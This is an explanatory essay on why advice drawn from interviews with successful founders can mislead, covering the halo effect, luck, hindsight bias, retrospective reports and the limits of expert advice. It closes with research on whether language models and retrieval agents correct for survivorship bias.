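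*The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (McElroy, 1979) describes a repeat of the experiment, by Downey, Chacko and McElroy, with groups that had a shared history. Their members had more to go on than people who had known each other for half an hour, but their descriptions still followed the feedback. An executive with ten years at a company knows far more about it than a student knows about a group, but has also known the company's results all that time, and those results may shape how the executive describes it.

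Staw's experiment leaves open the possibility that cohesion helps groups perform. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, which combines many earlier studies, found a small but reliable link between cohesion and performance. The link was stronger in studies that asked members how cohesive their group was than in studies where experimenters created the cohesion. The halo effect would produce this difference, but another possible explanation is that the experimenters created only weak cohesion.

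Collins's 6,000 articles don't solve the problem, because more evidence reduces random error but not a bias that the sources share. Suppose a great company and its comparison company have equally good cultures, each worth 6 out of 10, and individual judgments vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. Everyone also knows how the companies performed, so they add a point to the great company's score and subtract one from the other's. With four sources on each company, the average scores differ by about 2 points, give or take 1.4, and a careful researcher might attribute that to chance. With 400 sources on each, the difference is still about 2 points, but give or take 0.14, so the researcher would be almost certain that one culture was better even though they were equally good.

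The same applies to an agent that quotes 50 founders instead of three, when all 50 know how their companies turned out and may misremember what they thought beforehand. Rosenzweig notes that Collins's team also collected facts from public records, such as how often top managers left and how many shares the board owned. These facts avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

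### What the defenders can answer

Collins's studies were better designed than Peters and Waterman's because they included comparison companies. In *Built to Last*, Collins and Porras had already raised the toothbrushing objection, noting that successful and unsuccessful companies alike have buildings. Both that book and *Good to Great* address the objection by checking whether the comparison companies shared the same traits. Medical researchers similarly compare the habits of sick and healthy people. But the method works only if knowing the outcome doesn't change how the researchers measure the habits.

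With 11 pairs, even a halo that seems modest can mislead. If both companies in a pair were equally likely to look better on some quality, the great company would look better in all 11 pairs about once in 2,000 tries. If the halo makes the great company look better nine times out of ten, it will look better in all 11 pairs about 31% of the time, even when the companies don't differ on that quality.

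Collins also studied failure. *How Companies Go from Good to Great to Irrelevant* describes a second comparison group of six companies, including Rubbermaid, that rose in the same way and soon fell back. A later book, *How the Mighty Fall* (2009), is entirely about decline. This work answers the complaint that Collins looked only at winners. It also lets defenders reply that Circuit City, one of the 11, had perhaps stopped following the principles before it went bankrupt in 2008. That may be true, but someone would have to judge whether it had stopped without knowing about the bankruptcy, because otherwise no failure could ever count against the principles.

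The team was proud of having studied every company that met its criteria, rather than a sample. This addresses the worry that the 11 were untypical of companies with that pattern, but it doesn't rule out luck, since the 25 lucky companies in the calculation above would be a complete set too. Collins admitted in *What About Luck?* that the team hadn't examined luck as rigorously as other factors. He and Morten Hansen later argued that successful people get a better "return on luck". Their example in ABA Journal's *Study Finds Most Successful People Managed to Get the Best Return* is Bill Gates, who had the same early access to computers as many others but pursued the opportunity with "ferocious intensity". This may well be true of Gates but, as with Denrell's persistent founders, the example leaves out people who tried just as hard and failed.

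*In Search of Excellence* also has some support from comparisons. *In Search of Excellence Ten Years Later* compares 19 "excellent" American manufacturers with 50 others and finds differences on 22 measures connected with the eight principles. So the practices may not be common to all companies. But the excellent firms also earned higher returns on capital, so the practices may be a result of success.

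The strongest case for the bestsellers is that they can suggest theories, which must then be tested with other evidence. Many case-study researchers hold that extreme cases are useful for building theories because an unusual company can reveal something that is hard to notice in an ordinary one. An unrepresentative sample hardly matters for this purpose, though the halo effect can still suggest the wrong theory. Chatman and Flynn (2005), in *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research*, recommend that researchers begin by observing real situations and then test what they think they have seen. They also warn that people assume the testing will follow automatically, when in practice findings seldom pass between researchers who use different methods.

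Collins compared the findings in *Good to Great* to the laws of physics. Rosenzweig objects that no business practice could work like a physical law, because companies compete and a rival can always do the same thing better. Kmart, one of the companies Peters and Waterman called excellent, improved its purchasing, logistics and inventory management during the 1990s. But Wal-Mart and Target improved faster, and Kmart declared bankruptcy in 2002.

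## How well do people remember why they succeeded?

The bestsellers relied partly on managers' recollections, and an interview archive consists almost entirely of them. In an invented example, an agent answers the founder's question about one product by quoting the head of a very large company: "In March 2019 we had four months of cash left, so we dropped our second product. Everyone thought we were crazy, but I knew focus would save us, and it did." The founder plays the recording at the timestamp and finds that it matches the quotation word for word.

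The recording proves what the guest said in the interview, but not what the guest believed in March 2019. The founder faces a similar choice without knowing how it will end, so they need to know how risky the move looked at the time and how sure the guest was. The guest can supply this only from memory. According to conference slides from EGOS (2014), a European association of organization researchers, historians prefer documents written at the time and classify retrospective interviews as "testimony".

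### What knowing the outcome does

In the 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read no ending, and others read one of four possible endings, which the passage presented as true although only one was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

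Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average. Those who read that the British had won put the chance at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the students who had read an ending thought it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If a guest's memory worked the same way, a bet that had seemed 30% likely to succeed would seem in retrospect to have had a 46% chance.

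The endings also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students rated its relevance on a seven-point scale, giving it 4.3 if they had read no ending, 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. A guest who describes one customer's complaint as the turning point may also be judging its importance by the outcome. The company probably received many complaints that month, and this one fits what happened later.

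Asking people to set the ending aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who didn't, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points. Podcast hosts often ask guests to go back to the moment of a decision and describe how it felt. These experiments suggest that what guests now know will still influence their answers.

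Fischhoff's study with Ruth Beyth is closer to an interview than one about a distant war, because people had to recall their own judgments. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Beyth and Fischhoff asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

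Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, which would put the average person who knew an ending above about 73% of those who didn't. FORRT records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Research on hindsight bias extends well beyond Fischhoff's passages. *Hindsight Bias*, by Roese and Vohs (2012), counts more than 800 papers on it, in fields from medicine to sport. But published papers are a selected sample too, and nobody can say how large the bias is in a particular guest.

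### "I knew it would work"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts. The first is misremembering one's earlier judgment, as when a guest who gave the plan even odds remembers having been confident. The second is believing that the outcome had to happen (inevitability), and the third is believing that one saw it coming (foreseeability). The invented guest's "I knew focus would save us" could involve all three. A researcher with a record of the guest's earlier estimate could directly measure how far the memory had shifted, but not the other two parts, which are beliefs about how predictable the world was and how perceptive the guest is.

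Hindsight bias comes partly from the ordinary way people absorb news. Learning an outcome strengthens memories that fit it and makes those that don't less likely to come to mind. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Therese Louie in which people learned that a company's stock had gone up or down. Their spontaneous thoughts about the company then mostly matched the result they had heard. Similarly, the head of a successful company may easily recall customers who loved an early version of the product but have trouble recalling those who were indifferent.

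People also try to make sense of what happened, and Roese and Vohs report that a better story makes hindsight bias stronger. A surprising outcome can strengthen the bias further, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Podcast hosts favor guests who have both an unexpected success and a clear account of how it happened.

In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Two reasons come to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for certainty. A guest who has explained a company's growth on many stages with the same two or three reasons will find them very easy to produce. Asking the same guest for ten reasons might leave them less sure.

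The explanations also tend to be too simple. When people think about the future, they accept that many causes could lead to many results, but when they look back from a known result, they often settle on one cause. They tend to choose a person's deliberate action over a market force. Interviews encourage this because the interviewee is the person who took those actions.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite a 1991 review that combined many studies and found less hindsight bias among experts. A 2004 review that included more studies and defined expertise more strictly found no relation between expertise and the bias.

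Successful people may still have learned from experience that they misremember. Roese and Vohs point out that using hindsight to make today's decisions is sensible, and that the error lies in projecting it back onto the past. Research by Groß and colleagues supports this distinction. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, which repeats their work with some changes, reports that people who learned facts about a subject misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates about new cases. The learning that distorts a guest's memory of 2019 may also have improved their judgment. So a guest who can't accurately describe how they first made a decision could still be giving good advice when they say, "I would cut the second product sooner today."

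### Comparing memories with records

Very few guests have a record of what they expected, but Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used a survey that had collected such records. Interviewers asked Americans who were trying to start a business for the chance, from 0 to 100, that it would be operating in five years. Later interviews established who had given up. Of the 542 people whose progress was known, 208 had quit, and 198 of those had answered both the original question and a later one about what they thought the chances had been when they got involved.

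At the time, these 198 founders gave themselves a 77.3% chance on average. After quitting, they remembered an average of 58.8%. The median fell from 80% to 50%. Most had been serious about the business, since 92% had invested their own money.

Those averages understate how far off individual founders were, because some remembered being more optimistic than they had been, which partly canceled out the errors in the other direction. The typical founder was off by about 30 points in one direction or the other. The correlation between what founders had said and what they remembered saying was only 0.15, so the remembered numbers explained about 2% of the variation in the original ones.

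At least 11 months passed between the two answers, and founders with a longer gap didn't show more bias. Age and experience of running a business made no clear difference either, though people with postgraduate education showed less bias. If the distortion is complete within a year, interviewing a founder soon after a success would be little better than waiting a decade.

The comparison is imperfect because the two questions differed. The first was whether the business would be operating in five years, and the second was whether it would become an operating business at all. The second outcome is easier to achieve, so founders with perfect memories should have given higher numbers the second time, which makes the drop more striking. However, the second question also referred to an earlier moment, when the founder first got involved. Some founders may have become more confident between then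 and the first interview, so part of the 18.5-point difference may reflect a real change of mind.

Even so, the result helps explain why failure doesn't always teach founders to be realistic. A founder who remembers giving the company a 59% chance can blame its failure on ordinary bad luck, while one who remembers saying 77% has more reason to ask whether they are too optimistic. Of those who quit, 86% thought another start-up would have a better chance, and 39% said they would most certainly be involved in one.

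The survey didn't ask successful founders, who are the people in interview archives, to remember the odds of success they had given themselves. Cassar and Craig see two possibilities. Hindsight bias would make these founders remember higher odds than they gave at the time. But founders who want credit for their effort or ability might remember lower odds, because success is more impressive when it was unlikely. Research on other people doesn't settle which to expect. Roese and Vohs report that several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, while others found the opposite.

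Executives' accounts of their companies' past strategies can also be unreliable, even though a strategy seems easier to remember than a feeling about the odds. In *The past is the past: Or is it?* (Golden, 1992), chief executives reported their firms' current strategies, then described those same strategies from memory two years later. In 58% of cases, the second account disagreed with the first. Golden thought the errors were systematic and suggested that they came from either faulty memory or a wish to present past behavior in a good light.

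Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined Golden's study and concluded that the problem was less serious than the study suggested. They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable enough, meaning that it gives consistent answers when nothing has changed. With an unreliable measure, two reports by the same executive can differ even if the executive has forgotten nothing. Suppose a questionnaire sorts companies into four types, and an executive picks the right type 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two reports by that executive would differ about 59% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they would differ about 19% of the time.

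An unreliable questionnaire could therefore produce a figure like Golden's by itself. But Golden had validated the first set of reports, so they are less likely to have been that unreliable. Golden (1997) replied that Miller and colleagues hadn't fully represented important aspects of the earlier study. Golden also noted that researchers still used retrospective data, though perhaps more carefully than before.

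The condition set by Miller and colleagues is hard for a podcast to meet. Nobody has tested whether "How did you know it would work?" gets reliable answers, and guests answer it in their own words. Even consistent answers can be wrong, since a guest who has told the same story on ten podcasts may have misremembered it before the first. If an agent finds that story in several episodes, the repetitions aren't separate pieces of evidence for it.

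### How a useless course gets sincere testimonials

In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment that closely resembles a business testimonial. They asked students who wanted better study skills to rate their current ones, then randomly assigned them to a short course or a waiting list. Afterward, both groups tried to remember their original ratings. The course hadn't improved students' grades, but those who took it remembered rating their skills lower than they actually had. Students on the waiting list showed no such tendency.

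The most likely explanation for the difference is that people partly infer what they used to be like from their beliefs about change. Someone who believes that courses help, and has just finished one, concludes that they must have been worse before. Participants were assigned to the course at random, so the difference can't be explained by a greater tendency to exaggerate among people who chose it. Forgetting alone can't explain it either, because people on the waiting list had just as long to forget.

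Suppose a student rates their skills 5 out of 10 before a course and 5 again afterward, but remembers the first rating as 3 because they believe the course works. The student will sincerely report a two-point improvement and recommend the course to friends. A quotation of that recommendation would be accurate, even though the student's ratings showed no improvement.

The same thing can happen with a management practice. A founder introduces weekly planning meetings, expects them to bring order, and later remembers the months before them as more chaotic than they were. If the company was growing anyway, it really has improved, and the founder credits the meetings with both the real improvement and the imagined one. The founder can then describe in detail how bad things were, which makes the testimonial more persuasive. Finding out whether the meetings helped would require a description of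 the company written before they began and a comparison with a similar company that didn't hold them.

Six months later, Conway and Ross also asked the students about their grades that term. Those who had taken the course remembered doing better than they had. Even memories of specific, official facts such as grades can shift toward what a person believes should have happened.

### Knowing one's own reasons

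Even people who remember events perfectly may never have known why they acted as they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in 1977. In one of their studies, passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought was best. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, people cited qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

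Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own behavior. They infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and the inference feels like direct knowledge. On this view, a guest who explains a decision to drop a product may be giving the reason a sensible executive would have had.

In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised the main objection, that the test was unfair. A researcher can see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, but each shopper made one choice. Failing to notice a pattern across strangers' choices doesn't show that people are unaware of their own thinking. Two years later Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report thoughts they were paying attention to, particularly if someone asks during the task or soon after.

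The objection is sound, and it supports some testimonials more than others. Choosing stockings takes a moment, while deciding to drop a product may take weeks of argument. A founder who spent those weeks worrying about cash was certainly aware of the worry and could have told an interviewer about it the next day. Years later, the founder's answer would depend on memory, with all the problems described above.

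But Smith and Miller's reasoning makes it harder to believe founders about why their companies succeeded. If people can see the effect of focus only by comparing many companies, a founder with one company is in the same position as the shopper. The founder may know exactly why they dropped the second product without being able to tell whether dropping it saved the company.

### Which parts of an interview to trust

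Some claims in the invented quotation deserve much more trust than others. "In March 2019 we had four months of cash left, so we dropped our second product" contains a date, a bank balance and an action. Bank statements and old announcements could confirm all three, although the word "so" adds a claim about motive. "Everyone thought we were crazy" is weaker because "everyone" is unspecified. Former colleagues could comment, but they also know the outcome, which may affect what they remember.

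"I knew focus would save us" deserves much less trust, because the guest is recalling how confident they were, and the founders in Cassar and Craig's study couldn't recall that to within 30 points. An email or memo from that month would be better evidence. "And it did" is the weakest part because it is a claim about cause, and no document about one company could show what would have happened if the guest had kept both products. The guest is also judging the decision by the company's results, which is the halo effect.

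People can get even concrete facts wrong. Golden's executives misreported their own strategies, and the students misremembered their grades. But someone else can check a dated event, and a guest who knows this has a reason to be careful. Unflattering admissions also deserve somewhat more trust if people tend to recall their past in a flattering way. Stories of hardship are an exception, because having nearly run out of cash makes the eventual success look better.

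Tools built on interview archives often select the less trustworthy parts of the interviews. A program that searches for actionable insights, as the Lenny RAG server does, would probably keep the claim that focus saves companies and could easily leave out the date and the bank balance.

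## Do the best performers give the best advice?

A guest who misremembers 2019 may still know a great deal about running a company. Someone who has hired hundreds of people or sold to thousands of customers has learned things that outsiders haven't, even if the host's choice of guests was biased. This is a good reason to build an archive of practitioners' advice, provided that their experience made them skilled at what they advise on and that they can put that skill into words.

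Top performers sometimes can't explain how they do what they do. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell which infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers questioned the nurses about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs hadn't yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then created a program to teach the signs to new staff.

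The nurses had valuable knowledge, but it took skilled interviewers to draw it out and a second hospital to check it. Podcast hosts rarely question a guest about one decision in that much detail, and an agent searching the transcript can find only what the guest was able to put into words.

### Advice from better players

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people who do something well give better advice about it. In a series of studies with 8,693 adults, participants read advice from earlier players and then played Word Scramble, a game in which players make words from a set of letters. The advisers included weaker players as well as the best ones, so the researchers could compare their advice.

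Advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the others. Recipients thought it had helped more, though nobody had told them how well their adviser had played. The best performers had written more advice, and readers apparently took the greater quantity as a sign of better advice.

Skilled players may not know what they are doing right, just as the nurses didn't. ScienceBlog reports two other explanations from the researchers: top performers may be poor at communicating what they know, and a long list of suggestions may contain more than anyone can use. An AI agent can easily produce long lists. A founder who receives five insights from three guests, followed by key takeaways, could well make the same mistake as the players.

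A short word game is a limited test of this. The Psychologist points out that players might have benefited from the longer advice with more time to absorb it. The researchers also stress that an adviser's performance can sometimes be a useful guide. Most adults already know how to make words from letters, so even an excellent player has little to teach them. A founder who has never sold software to a hospital could learn much more from someone who has.

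### Advice to real companies

In a field experiment for *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) randomly paired the founders of 100 Indian technology start-ups to advise each other on managing people. Some of the founders were active managers, who held regular meetings, set goals consistently and gave employees frequent feedback. Two years later, companies whose founders had talked to an active manager were 28% larger and 10 percentage points less likely to have failed than those whose founders had talked to a passive one.

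Because the pairing was random, the result can't be due to better founders seeking out better advisers. But active managers may also have been clearer or more energetic advisers, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the practices they recommended. The study compared two kinds of adviser, so part of the gap could also come from harm done by the passive managers' advice. Founders with MBAs or experience of a start-up accelerator (a short training program for new companies) didn't respond to the advice, perhaps because they already had firm views on management.

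The researchers classified the advisers by how they managed, not by how successful they were. The founders also met in person, so an adviser could ask about the other company before recommending anything, which a guest in a recording can't do.

Advice from an AI mentor had mixed results in Kenya, even though the mentor could ask questions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small business owners from May to November 2023. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 links to business training guides. The researchers instructed the assistant to act as an expert business mentor, ask about the business, and offer three to five strategies that were easy to carry out.

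Otis and colleagues couldn't detect an average effect of the assistant on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the assistant had no effect on those owners.

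Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

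Data in the study's appendix also suggest how copying successful people can go wrong. Among owners without the assistant, 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, compared with 48% of all owners. These practices therefore pass the Bayes test, and advice drawn from interviews with the stronger owners might well have included them. The assistant raised the share of weaker owners who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%, close to the stronger owners' share, but the weaker owners' results got worse.

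The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, not the practices, so this doesn't prove that discounts or advertising did the damage. The stronger owners also wrote more about their changes, and after adjusting for that, the gap between them and the weaker owners is small enough to be chance. But a discount could plausibly help a shop with healthy margins and hurt one that barely covers its costs. The trial used a 2023 model, and newer ones may make fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to choose among the suggestions they get.

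The Indian founders spoke to each other and the Kenyan assistant generated its own advice, so neither experiment tested an archive of testimonials. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) came closer with a trial of 515 high-growth start-ups, all of which received AI tools and technical training. A randomly selected group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard).

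Buteau's summary of the trial describes some of the cases. One company, Gamma, had arranged its work so that a single product manager could keep releasing features without an engineering team. Another, FazeShift, had automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers. Compared with the other group, the start-ups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI in their own businesses, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue.

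These selected success stories seem to have helped. The founders could benefit from them without knowing how often Gamma's approach works, because the stories gave them ideas to look for in their own companies. A founder who automates invoicing can see within weeks whether it saves time, and can go back to the old method if it doesn't. Dropping a product is much harder to reverse, so a founder needs to know more about the odds before trying it.

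The trial doesn't isolate the effect of telling stories. The comparison group's workshops weren't about AI, so a plain list of possible uses might have worked just as well. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, so a typical participant shouldn't expect to double its revenue. Buteau also notes that the trial lasted only ten weeks, too short to find out whether any of the changes caused problems later.

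### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and if they get prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs.

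Fire commanders often meet both conditions. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it did. Someone predicting the price of an individual stock doesn't meet the first, because if public information reliably pointed to a higher price, buyers would already have pushed it up. The environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but better decisions reliably improve the odds. Annie Duke, a guest in Lenny's Wisdom and a former professional poker player, has had plenty of practice at deciding when to fold. But Duke's advice on when to shut down a product would need other support, such as research on companies that did so.

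An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. People who succeed by luck in an unpredictable field can come to believe they are skilled. Kahneman and Klein write that many celebrated strategic decisions based on gut feeling owe more to luck than to genius.

People who often interview job candidates, as executives do, aren't necessarily good at judging them. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put personnel selectors among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Kahneman had done similar work in the Israeli army, interviewing and testing candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

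The problem is probably poor feedback. An executive who has interviewed 500 people and hired 50 never learns how the other 450 would have done. The results for the 50 arrive slowly, and the executive may influence them by giving the best projects to the hires who seemed most impressive. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of a self-fulfilling prediction. An early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them.

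An executive may be excellent at some parts of hiring and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule among professionals. An executive can see within minutes whether a question has put a nervous candidate at ease, and learns within days whether the candidate will accept an offer, so their advice on those points deserves more trust than their advice on how to spot a future star.

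A founder who enters a new market every five years chooses a market only four times in 20 years, while a marketer who tests two advertisements a week sees about 100 results in one year. The founder also waits years for each result, which depends on competitors, investors and the economy as well as on the choice. There may be reliable signs of a good market, such as customers who already pay for a bad product, but nobody can learn them from four attempts. An investor who has watched hundreds of start-ups has more cases to learn from, though the feedback is just as slow.

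Like choosing a market, betting everything on one product is something few guests have done more than once or twice. An archive will therefore contain better-founded advice on running a sales call than on whether to make that bet.

### What a single account can teach

Companies still have to make rare decisions before they have seen enough cases. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organizations learn from rare events. They can examine each event in more detail and consider several interpretations. They can also consider events that nearly happened or might have happened, as airlines do when they study near collisions.

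Near misses are ambiguous. When two planes almost collide, an airline can conclude that its flights are dangerous or that its safety procedures work. The invented guest who dropped a second product with four months of cash left tells the story as proof that focus works. A listener could equally see it as the story of a company that almost closed, and ask what would have happened if one large customer had paid two months late.

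The guest's account shows that a company can survive on one product, and the guest may also explain how this one did it. Suppose the guest describes telling the largest customers first, offering them a year to switch, and moving the support staff before the engineers. A founder who has already decided to drop a product can use those steps as a starting plan. They might not be the best steps, since the company could have succeeded despite them, but they are more useful to that founder than a rule about focus. A full transcript is better for this purpose than an extracted lesson, which would probably leave them out.

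A story can also suggest what to check. If the guest mentions that their biggest customer bought the main product only because it worked with the second one, the founder can check whether any of their own customers bought for the same reason. The answer comes from the founder's own sales records, so it doesn't matter that the guest was an unusual case. But successful guests mention only some of the things worth checking. A founder whose company closed after dropping its second product might have added another, such as a bank loan that fell due as soon as revenue dropped.

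## Do language models correct for one-sided evidence?

An agent that searches an archive of quotes from successful founders could warn its user that the unsuccessful ones are missing. Most language models can explain survivorship bias when asked. But a founder who asks whether to bet everything on one product doesn't mention the bias, and the people quoted in the archive have little reason to. The model has to recognize the bias unprompted and adjust its answer to account for it.

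### Two places where failures go missing

Failures can be missing from a model's training text as well as from the passages it retrieves. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes the training problem using conditional probability. If most writing about business concerns firms that survived (S = 1), a model learns something close to p(x | S = 1), the pattern of traits among survivors, when it should learn p(x), the pattern among all firms. The paper cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that models tend to favor the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts. This fits the argument, but there could also be a sensible reason to favor large companies, such as their lower risk.

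*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) makes a similar claim about science, where journals publish successes more readily than failures. It proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. Its hypothesis, which it does not test, is that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would give some failed trials a high chance of success, so a fairer check would compare the models' average forecast across all the trials with the share that succeeded.

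Models may also have learned people's habits of explaining success. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave three open models short statements about someone succeeding or failing, in settings from school to the workplace, and had them choose an explanation. The models tended to credit success to effort or ability and to blame failure on bad luck or a hard task, although the smallest of the three tended to choose outside causes for both. A model that applied this habit to companies would count a company's success in favor of its founder's practices but attribute its failure to bad luck.

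Retrieval adds a separate problem, because the documents a search returns can all be highly relevant yet cover the same side of an issue, as *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out. Retrieved passages can also make a model leave out things it would otherwise have said. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared medical answers written with and without retrieval, checking each for points that a good answer had to include. When the search failed to find support for a point, models became less likely to make it. GPT-4o's coverage of such points fell from 58.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46.7% to 39.4%.

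If business advice works the same way, a model that would mention from memory that most startups fail might leave this out after reading three interviews with founders whose startups survived. The drop for GPT-4o was small, so a capable model might lose little. But such points stayed in the medical answers because of support that an archive of successes would never provide.

### A test of survivorship bias

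*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including survivorship bias. Each test takes place in one of 200 invented management situations. In the survivorship test, a manager has to pick good cases from a pool of good and bad ones, and the model rates on a seven-point scale how important a certain trait is for telling them apart.

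In one version, the model learns what percentage of the good cases and what percentage of the bad cases have the trait. Both figures lie between 90% and 95%, so the trait is about as useful as toothbrushing is for spotting successful executives. In the other version, the model sees only the figure for the good cases. The score compares the two ratings:

score = (rating with one figure − rating with both figures) / the larger of the two ratings

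A model that rates the trait 2 when it sees both figures and 6 when it sees only one would score (6 − 2) / 6, or about 0.67. A score of zero means that leaving out the figure did not change the rating.

| Developer | Survivorship scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 0.79; GPT-4o mini 0.30; GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.01 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 0.82; 70B 0.73; 8B 0.39; Llama 3.2 3B 0.07; 1B 0.12 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.72; Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.52; Gemma 2 27B 0.72; 9B 0.34 |
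| Mistral | Mistral Large 0.64; Mistral Small 0.72 |
| Microsoft | WizardLM-2 8x22B 0.06; 7B 0.16; Phi-3.5 0.00 |
| Others | Claude 3 Haiku 0.39; Qwen2.5 72B 0.48; Yi-Large 0.64 |

The average was about 0.4, which put survivorship bias among the strongest of the 30 biases. The larger models from OpenAI, Meta and Google generally scored higher than the smaller ones. The smaller models didn't necessarily reason better, because a model that rates the trait 6 in both versions scores zero even though it has ignored the figure showing that the trait is useless. GPT-4o may have scored so high partly because it took that figure into account when it was given.

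Some increase is also reasonable. Suppose 92% of good cases have a trait and you know nothing about the bad ones. The share among the bad cases could be anything from 0 to 100%, so your best guess would probably be well below 92%, and the trait would look useful. It would be better to ask for the missing percentage, but the models had to pick a number from the scale. They could reason freely before choosing, but the score doesn't reflect whether they noticed that the percentage was missing.

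Malberg and colleagues also tested for the halo effect and hindsight bias, and all 20 models scored above zero on both. In the hindsight test, models assessed an estimate by independent evaluators, and their assessments moved closer to the true value when they were told it. A similar model reading an interview would know that the company succeeded, so it might well accept a guest's claim that the success was foreseeable.

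### What newer models do

The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published results from the survivorship test for models released in 2025 or 2026. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reused 30 items from the same benchmark to study models that reason at length, but it covered six other biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) also left out survivorship bias. The models it tested gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases on average. Larger models tended to be less biased, whereas on the survivorship test they were usually more biased.

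Results from one bias or model family can't substitute for results from another. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that could search for information and found a confirmation effect of 42 to 44 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6, 15 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, and no detectable effect in Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, might make an agent search for more guests who agree with the first.

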